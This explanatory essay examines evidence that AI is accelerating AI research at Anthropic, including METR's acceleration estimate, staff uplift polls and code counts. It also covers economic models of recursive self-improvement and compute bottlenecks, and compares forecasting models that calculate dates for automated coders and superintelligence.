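A one-off jump can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If the underlying rate had stayed at 15 points a year but one unusually large model had added 14 points, the year's gain would again be 29. The difference matters for forecasts because a single jump of that size brings every later milestone forward by about 11 months, whereas a lasting doubling of the rate halves the wait for each one.

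Such a jump may have occurred with Claude Mythos Preview, which rose sharply on METR's time-horizon chart. dprkay thinks METR has ruled out a jump alone, because later models kept improving quickly. But a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points well. If so, Anthropic's progress has still sped up, but by less than the headline suggests.

The index also consists mostly of tasks with easily checked answers. Newsroom America's example of work that is hard to check is choosing a new research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. The doubling may not extend to research that needs this kind of judgement, since models still did poorly on the judgement tasks in METR's November update. METR also lists reasons why 1.9 could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly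 than AI's effects on real work.

### How much of it AI caused

METR has much less evidence for attributing the acceleration to AI. Measuring AI's contribution directly would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have moved in 2026 with the same people and chips but no AI, and there is no otherwise identical company without AI to compare it with.

The case for AI as the cause therefore rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative. Use of AI rose over the same period, and what staff told METR is consistent with AI having caused a doubling. But researchers may also have had better ideas or run more experiments, and METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

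Anthropic gave a different explanation in the spring. In a passage that the forum user andsoitis reposted in April, the company attributed the gain it could identify to specific advances that human researchers had made without much help from the AI of the time. Todd likewise argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was probably not yet making researchers productive enough to explain the leap to Mythos. METR's 80% doesn't contradict either of them, because it is an estimate for October, when Anthropic had already been using the stronger models for months. But it does mean that the year's 29 points have more than one cause.

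AI progress has also nearly doubled in speed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length. AI agents could only manage tasks of a few minutes then, so they can hardly have been doing much of the research. Progress can evidently speed up this much for other reasons.

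The acceleration factor is 1.9, which is 0.9 more than if there had been no acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of that 0.9, as METR guesses, the factor due to AI is about 1.7, which matches the number the AI Futures Project took from the assessment. If AI accounts for only 40%, the factor is about 1.4.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that supplied snippets of code, to agents that wrote whole files, to agents that now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, which has no date yet, is Claude building its own successor.

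Anthropic also reported that its staff had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what that implies for uplift, which is how many times more productive a person is with AI than without it. Eight times the code is not eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. In one standard economic model, research output is

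R = C^a × T^(1−a)

where C is the amount of code, T is everything else researchers do, and a is the share of the work that coding represents. If coding is half the work and only C has grown, then eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the research. If coding is a third of the work, it gives exactly twice as much. Kwa tried several models and got an uplift above 2 from all of them, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

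That condition looks doubtful. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If coding is half the work, the same formula gives an uplift of 6.7. The two counts may use slightly different baselines, but it is hard to believe that researchers more than doubled their output in one quarter. More likely, once code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for a lot of code they would never have bothered to write.

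In September, Anthropic tried to measure research more directly. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from this trend that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027. However, Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and humans still supervised the work that Claude "led". Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, and that few contributions were fully autonomous.

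Claude's share of the work is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude had finished its 26% instantly while people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real effect is presumably larger, because Claude helps with the rest too.

Anthropic's August risk report, which assesses the dangers its models pose, was more cautious. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Benzinga (2026), it had also become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high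 than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

The August figure compares research with AI to research without it, while METR's 1.9 compares this year with earlier ones, so Anthropic's public statement could have been literally true. METR still concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In November McCandlish promised another report within weeks, including Anthropic's own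 analysis of its speed.

### Why twelvefold uplift is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report far higher numbers than any of these. The forum thread *wunan's Shortform* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the one for Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports the October average, which it says was double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

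| Model that staff were using | Uplift they reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 |

METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people put little effort into. In its spring review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey of the company's staff for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

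People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and could use AI on a random half of them. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

That trial used AI from early 2025 and is now out of date as evidence that AI slows programmers down. The AI's faults were real. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes follow-up work in which code from AI agents often passed automatic tests but rarely passed manual review. By early 2026, METR had newer data in which developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range included no effect. That figure probably understates the time saved, because many developers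 had refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI.

The study still matters as evidence about self-reports, but the error it found is too small to account for a reported uplift as high as 12. The developers felt 1.25 times as fast as usual but were really about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff, who reported the uplift of 12, make the same error, their true uplift is 8. METR (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds that surveys generally give larger gains than field experiments, but it can't say how much larger.

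The bigger difficulty is that it's unclear what people count as uplift. A researcher who used to draw one graph by hand and now has agents draw twelve may honestly report a twelvefold uplift, although the other eleven graphs add little. Redwood Research similarly complains that Anthropic never made clear what it meant by the fourfold claim for Mythos. Redwood still considers surveys one of the best available sources on models the public can't use, and it wants companies to run careful ones and publish the details.

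### From one person's speed to the company's

Even if the uplift of 12 were accurate, AI progress would not be 12 times as fast. Researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need chips, and AI that writes the code in a minute doesn't shorten a training run that takes a week. Larger training runs also improve models without any new ideas, and METR found that the size of training runs had not been growing any faster.

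An invented example gives a sense of the difference. Let the rate at which researchers find better methods be proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments), and let better methods supply half of all progress, with larger training runs supplying the rest. If everyone becomes 12 times as productive and nothing else changes, better methods arrive √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. Overall progress then speeds up by

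½ × 3.5 + ½ × 1 ≈ 2.2

This is close to METR's estimate, but it doesn't confirm what the staff said, because an uplift of 4 would give an acceleration of 1.5, which METR also considers possible. METR's full range of accelerations, 1.3 to 3, corresponds to uplifts from 2.6 to 25. Nobody can use either the polls or the index to confirm the other without knowing how much research depends on computing power.

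### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how well AI agents do on real research work. Naam, who uses OpenAI's success rates and similar figures from Google to criticize METR's chart, complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code, but that figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's counts of code.

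OpenAI's finding that agents still fail at most long tasks is compatible with METR's assessment, which concerns how fast whole models improve. A researcher can give an agent ten jobs, discard the six that fail and still save time. Full automation is harder because nobody would be there to discard the failures. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress" towards that goal.

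### Whether the pace will keep rising

In an analysis that Anthropic redacted, METR looked for limits on new methods, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found none likely to stop progress within a year. It changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information. METR therefore treats still faster progress as a significant risk, which is a weaker claim than predicting it.

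One year at double the old pace is consistent with different timelines. A milestone that was six years away at the old pace would take Anthropic three years if it stays at twice that pace, but two if its pace doubles again in the second year, to four times the old one. METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from a single straight line fitted to all the data since October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of that period.

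## The theory that AI research would speed itself up

Better AI can do more research, which could keep AI progress accelerating, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. I. J. Good thought that once machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even if AI did all AI research, progress could still slow down because discoveries might get harder faster than the AI got better.

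For superintelligence to arrive soon after AI takes over AI research, five things have to be true:

1. AI can do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. Better software then supplies more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones.
3. The extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of making discoveries.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as chips for experiments or new data, runs short first.
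5. AI that is superhuman at AI research soon becomes superhuman at everything else.

Someone who gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument only a 33% chance. Superintelligence could still come by a slower route.

AI has made its most visible progress on doing the research work itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Coding agents already do much of the designing. AI also appears to be improving at choosing ideas, which had looked like the part that would stay human. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Making a single decision well is still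 far from running a research programme for a year, and Anthropic wrote in June that AI able to build its own successor was "not inevitable".

### When growth speeds up and when it fades

Economists describe the race with an equation that they also use for technology in general:

(1/A) × dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and the left side is its growth rate. R is research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when many researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make as A rises, and δ is a constant.

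While people do the research, R doesn't depend on A, and a company has to keep hiring to stop its progress from slowing. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. This ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

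Suppose that λ = 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the later ones add up like this:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | Never |

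When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the total time for all of them is finite. It equals 1/(1 − f) times the length of the first doubling, where f is the factor in the second column. The total is 3.4 times the first doubling for r = 2 and 9.2 times for r = 1.2. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 2, the total rises from 3.4 to 6.3 times the first doubling, so duplicated work slows an explosion without preventing it.

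No real software could double endlessly. With r = 2, the tenth doubling would take eight days and the twentieth six hours, but researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Efficiency also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that code already using 50% of a chip's capacity can improve only twofold. The equation is useful for judging whether growth would speed up at first, but it stops being useful long before A reaches infinity.

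### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates made in roughly this way. These include estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and by Davidson and Tom Houlden, both for Forethought; estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues; and two figures from Epoch AI.

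| Source | Evidence | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Doubling times in software | Not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Language models and company inputs | About 1 | Not given |
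| Tadepalli, 2026 | Cost of running and training models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only Epoch AI's range for language models lies entirely above 1. The central estimates are so close to 1, the dividing line, that small changes in the data would reverse the conclusion.

The data are poor, so estimates of r could change a lot. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1 by assuming that efficiency and research input each triple every year. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year for the main stage of training at the largest scale to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If input still triples, those two figures give an r of 0.83 and 2.1. The growth in input is also uncertain. Tadepalli counts only staff, whose numbers grow about 2.4-fold a year. If input triples instead, Tadepalli's estimate of r falls from 1.07 to 0.84.

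All these estimates also treat research as a single quantity that anyone can supply. As Tadepalli points out, this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, enough copies of a weak AI would replace a strong one. Tadepalli's own model instead requires both that AI get more efficient at the research tasks it can do and that the share of tasks it can do keep growing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only the share grows, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks and gains no researchers.

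Tadepalli estimates how fast the share grows by combining METR's time-horizon trend with the lengths of 96 METR tasks. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the research that still needs people. This is much faster than an explosion requires, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, both requirements held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency alone failed in another 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The optimistic result about tasks needs particular caution because METR's tasks are easy to check and may be a poor guide to AI research.

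### How strong the loop is now

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. For the present, when AI only helps, Cunningham and colleagues use a version that outsiders can try to measure:

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per 2.7-fold gain in efficiency) > 1

They take r to be 1 and estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Progress would then keep speeding itself up if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

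The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% a point over 16 points. That is probably too high, since people overestimate their own uplift and their labour is only one part of research. Even the twelvefold uplift that staff reported in October would only just reach 15% a point over 16 points, and the model they were using was presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

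However, an average over a year and a half could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, had found none of the evidence for a bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

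### Whether research would run out of chips

The most serious objection to a fast explosion is that AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A company could have a million brilliant AI researchers waiting for the same few data centres. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists write research effort as

R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

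K is computing power for experiments, L is labour, whether human or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Labour alone can keep raising R if σ is above 1, but only up to a limit if σ is below 1. With equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies R by at most 32 when σ is 0.83 and by 2 when σ is 0.5, and gives no gain when σ is 0.

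Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from companies' spending. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should buy much more computing per researcher. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58. If that figure is right, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

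They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. In that case, each experiment has become more expensive even though each calculation has become cheaper. The same data then gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require r to be effectively infinite, which means that discoveries would have to get easier as A rose, and even a fixed human staff could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

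So the answer depends on which kind of experiment researchers need, and the data can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs that year. The two figures probably define research differently, and a constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ. But if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

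Even the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1, is unfavourable to an explosion. Labour and chips can then replace each other to some extent, but only labour's share of research counts towards the feedback, so the condition becomes r × (1 − γ) > 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research is also a third, r has to be above 3, and none of the central estimates in the table is close to that.

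People who expect an explosion reply that clever researchers waste fewer experiments and can learn from small ones. If a result at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand small tests with the computing power that one full-scale test needs. They also point out that the number of chips per researcher has changed enormously since 2014 without either chips or researchers becoming an absolute limit, although this reply is weaker if progress depends on the number of near-full-size experiments.

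Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. This is a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that better methods have helped large models more than small ones. If so, AI could discover methods that a company lacks the chips to use. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that this happened because companies expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that suit large models. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods and find them.

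A ceiling could also be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, considers the case in which ρ is −0.2, so σ is 0.83. Unlimited superintelligent labour would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold, enough at first to fit a decade's progress into four months, but progress would later slow. Suppose that efficiency now triples every year, r is 1.2, λ is 1, and AI labour suddenly becomes unlimited while the number of chips stays fixed. With research effort at 32 times today's level, the first six doublings of efficiency would take about 13 months and the next six would take 34 years. The first six would still make AI software 64 times as efficient, so it could improve a great deal before progress slowed.

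Bottlenecks can arise within the software too. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples only up to a certain height. It clears the low branches very quickly and then can do nothing more until someone builds a taller robot. AI might also improve only one part of a system. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary burst of progress like these a "growth spurt". The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could be a growth spurt or the start of an explosion, and the two would look the same for some time.

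### From superhuman research to superhuman everything

The argument so far concerns software efficiency, and a superintelligence needs more than that. A 64-fold gain could let a company run 64 times as many copies of the same AI, but they would still make the same mistakes. It could also let the company train a better model, as if it had 64 times the chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each 2.7-fold gain adds 6.5 points on the ECI, so the better model would score about 27 points higher. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points. But no ECI score or time horizon marks superintelligence, and the ECI reflects only abilities that benchmarks test.

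Cunningham and colleagues make this problem explicit by separating the narrow capability AI needs to improve its own algorithms from the broad capability it needs for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability enters the feedback loop. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI efficient while its broad abilities improved slowly, because they depended on data that nobody had. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and expect it to favour work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics, over messier fields.

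This fits what has happened so far. In September GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but in November METR's staff found that none of the models' designs for new AI tests were useful. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* had predicted that AI would become reliable at many more tasks without becoming intelligent enough to transform whole fields. That prediction now looks wrong for mathematics but still plausible for much other work.

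The last step might be quick because AI researchers can improve learning itself. AI systems need far more examples than people, who can become good at a new job after months of practice. If automated researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, or one that kept learning while in use, AI could pick up unfamiliar skills without a separate research effort for each. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system might find such a method by chance while pursuing better benchmark scores. But nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency this would take, or whether it depends much on efficiency at all. The equation has no variable for this step, so even an exact value of r would not give a date for superintelligence.

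### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that laboratories set the pace of change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, because better methods have to become useful products, and then people and institutions have to change their habits. Some of the learning also has to happen in the real world. Developers of self-driving cars had to gather experience on public roads gradually, since mistakes there can kill people, and a faster-thinking AI would still have needed that experience.

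One reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else, because they adopt their own tools as soon as the tools work, and a failed experiment uses up only computing time. Cunningham and colleagues' model supports this, since in its central loop AI improves algorithms and better algorithms improve AI, without involving the rest of the economy. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes between models, which improve quickly, and effects on society, which depend on adoption. It suggests that better AI will remove the obstacles to adoption less easily than people assume.

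The reply works for AI research but is much less convincing for the step to superhuman ability at everything. Someone learning to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty has to find out how other people react, and those people don't react faster because the learner thinks faster. An AI might compensate by learning more from each attempt, from records of past attempts or from simulations. If it couldn't, the delay would slow the growth of its abilities as well as their use, and a company could have a superhuman AI researcher for years without having a superintelligence.

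Slow adoption could also hold back research, since customers and investors pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. These obstacles matter if research needs ever larger experiments, which require more money and more data centres. They would matter less if software alone can drive an explosion, because a company would then need only the chips it already has.

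## Models that calculate a date for superintelligence

An estimate of r indicates whether AI research would speed itself up, but a date also requires numbers for how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how capable it has to become. Several forecasters have combined all of these in one computer model that calculates the date. Readers can see which numbers came from measurement and which are guesses, and can try their own guesses.

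### The brain as a target

The best known of the early models is a 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Its milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Kurzweil had worked out when a computer would run as fast as a brain. Cotra worked out when somebody could afford to train an AI as capable as one, which happens in the first year that

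money spent × operations per dollar × software efficiency ≥ operations required

The product on the left is called effective compute because it counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. All three factors had been growing, so Cotra could extend their trends.

Nobody could measure the right-hand side, so Cotra took several estimates from biology. The lowest is 10²⁴ operations, which a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest is about 10⁴¹, the number of operations that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted these and several estimates in between by judgement. The median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's review of earlier methods. In 2022 Cotra revised it to about 2040.

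The lowest anchor has turned out to be too low. GPT-4 needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and it did not cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The remaining range is enormous, but it matters less the faster effective compute grows. The two extremes are 51 years apart if effective compute grows tenfold every three years, but only 17 years apart if it grows tenfold every year.

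Two later models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept the brain as the target but let AI help with the research. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate the first 20%. As AI automates more of these tasks, software improves faster, which raises effective compute again. GATE also includes the wider economy, where AI's earnings can pay for more AI. With its median settings, it gives AGI in 2034. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but computing power and software both improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer figures it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

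### Stage one: automating coding

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 uses METR's time horizons instead of the brain to set its target. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote out the equations in the discussion beneath *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The first stage calculates when an Automated Coder will arrive:

1. Take METR's trend in time horizons and plot it against effective compute instead of against the date.
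2. Extend the trend until it reaches the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. This gives the effective compute required.
3. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. It has to match today's uplift and reach 100% at the required effective compute.
4. Simulate the growth of computing power, staff and software until AI gets there.

During the fourth step, partial automation already speeds up the work. The model combines the labour on different coding tasks by the rule

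coding labour = [average over all tasks of (labour on that task)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

A negative ρ means that abundant labour on one task hardly makes up for a shortage on another. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, the programmers can put twice as much labour into each of the rest, and coding labour rises by a factor of (½ × 2⁻²)^(−½), or about 2.8. The model takes roughly the square root of that because people and programs working in parallel interfere with one another, so coding goes about 1.7 times as fast.

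METR measured the time horizons, and there are reasonable estimates of how fast computing power is growing. The required horizon is a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo set it at three years of human work and Lifland at about 125 years. Kwa thinks either is far more than necessary. The modellers also had to judge whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and by how much.

### Stage two: automating research taste

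An Automated Coder writes the code for an experiment, but somebody still has to choose the experiment. The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher and uses this rule:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour and on computing power for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so once coding is nearly free, chips hold the work back. Taste is the value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and somebody at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, which gives roughly

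taste = 3.7^(z/3)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the median. AI's z rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor. In the simulation, AI replaces every researcher whose taste it exceeds, and the company's taste is the average of whoever is left. This makes little difference while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, but a great deal once it passes the best.

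Almost all of this is judgement. Lifland's group surveyed twelve people about how taste varies among researchers and recommends taking the answers "with a huge grain of salt". The formula also has to work far outside the human range. At nine standard deviations it gives a taste of about 50, and Kwa says he has no idea whether such a researcher would find ideas 50 times better. The modellers also disagree about how fast AI's taste improves. In August 2026, Lifland put the slope at 2.3 and Kokotajlo at 3.

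### Stage three: from superhuman research to superintelligence

In the last stage, AI does all the research, and better software gives it better taste. Software efficiency follows the equation behind r, in which β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, then each doubling of AI's research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. Lifland's median settings are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, and better taste alone would not cause an explosion. But the settings are uncertain, and the doublings get shorter in 38% of his simulations.

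More chips and better coding have the opposite effect, so superintelligence can arrive quickly even without an explosion driven by research taste. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three. He raised these by hand to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that helps design and manufacture chips. The arrival of superintelligence is the model's least certain output, because the model simulates only research and then estimates skill at everything else from skill at research.

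### How far one number moves the date

Going from a horizon of half an hour to one of 125 work-years takes 19 doublings, so a small change in the time per doubling can move the date considerably. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings gave a date of late 2029 for an Automated Coder. When he made every doubling equally hard, the date moved to 2034. If the doublings are equally hard but take only four months each, the date is 2030.

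Lifland's settings are even more sensitive. His simulations had a median of late 2030. When one of the modellers started from the website's default settings and made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, the model put the Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the current doubling time to nine and a half months instead gave almost the same dates.

Kwa complains in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the number for how much easier doublings get could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He built a model with eight parameters instead of 33 and left time horizons out. Its central rule relates the share f of AI research that AI can do to effective compute E:

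f/(1 − f) = (E/E½)^v

E½ is the level at which AI can do half the research, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. People do the rest, so they get through the research twice as fast at 50% automation and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

A rough version of the calculation is simple. Raising the share of research AI can do from 50% to 99% multiplies the left side by 99, so E has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa thinks 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, which makes the factor between about a thousand and 240 million. He assumes computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, or thirteenfold together. If AI could do half the research in January 2026 and growth continued at that rate, AI would reach 99% some time between September 2028 and the middle of 2033.

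Kwa's simulations also allow for a lower starting point, growing help from AI and a later slowdown in computing power, and their median is 2032. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it down. He says he spent about 15 hours on the work and that the parameters are educated guesses. He could not test the model against past data because AI did so little research before 2025. His result shows that a date in the early 2030s does not depend on the time-horizon trend. However, he borrowed much of the model's structure from the AI Futures Project, so GATE's 2034 is better independent evidence.

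### The first AI 2027 model and its critic

The dates published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 came from a cruder model. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that matches a company's best programmer, works 30 times as fast and can run 30 times as many copies as the company has programmers. In one of the model's two versions, the forecasters estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need and extended METR's trend until it reached that horizon. They gave roughly equal weight to an exponential curve and to one that rises faster.

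A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique in June 2025. One objection was that "faster than exponential" describes infinitely many curves. titotal drew two that fit METR's data closely. On one, the time horizon becomes infinite by 2030, and on the other it is only a few months by then. Since the data fit both curves, the forecast depended mostly on the forecasters' reasons for choosing one.

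Another was that the result hardly depended on how good AI was at the time. Suppose that the first doubling takes five months, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten work-years. AI reaches that horizon in 41 months if it starts from 15 minutes, and in 45 months if it starts from 15 seconds. A sixtyfold difference in ability therefore changes the date by only four months, compared with two and a half years on an exponential curve, where every doubling takes five months. The forecasters had also entered the starting horizon as exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate had wide error bars.

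The modellers accepted several of the detailed criticisms. They admitted that a graph they posted on social media did not show a typical run of the model, dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve, and agreed that a benchmark used in the second version gave results inconsistent with the time-horizon trend. They still thought that a forecast based partly on guesses was better than none. They also kept their main argument for the faster curve, that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length and its time horizon must then be infinite.

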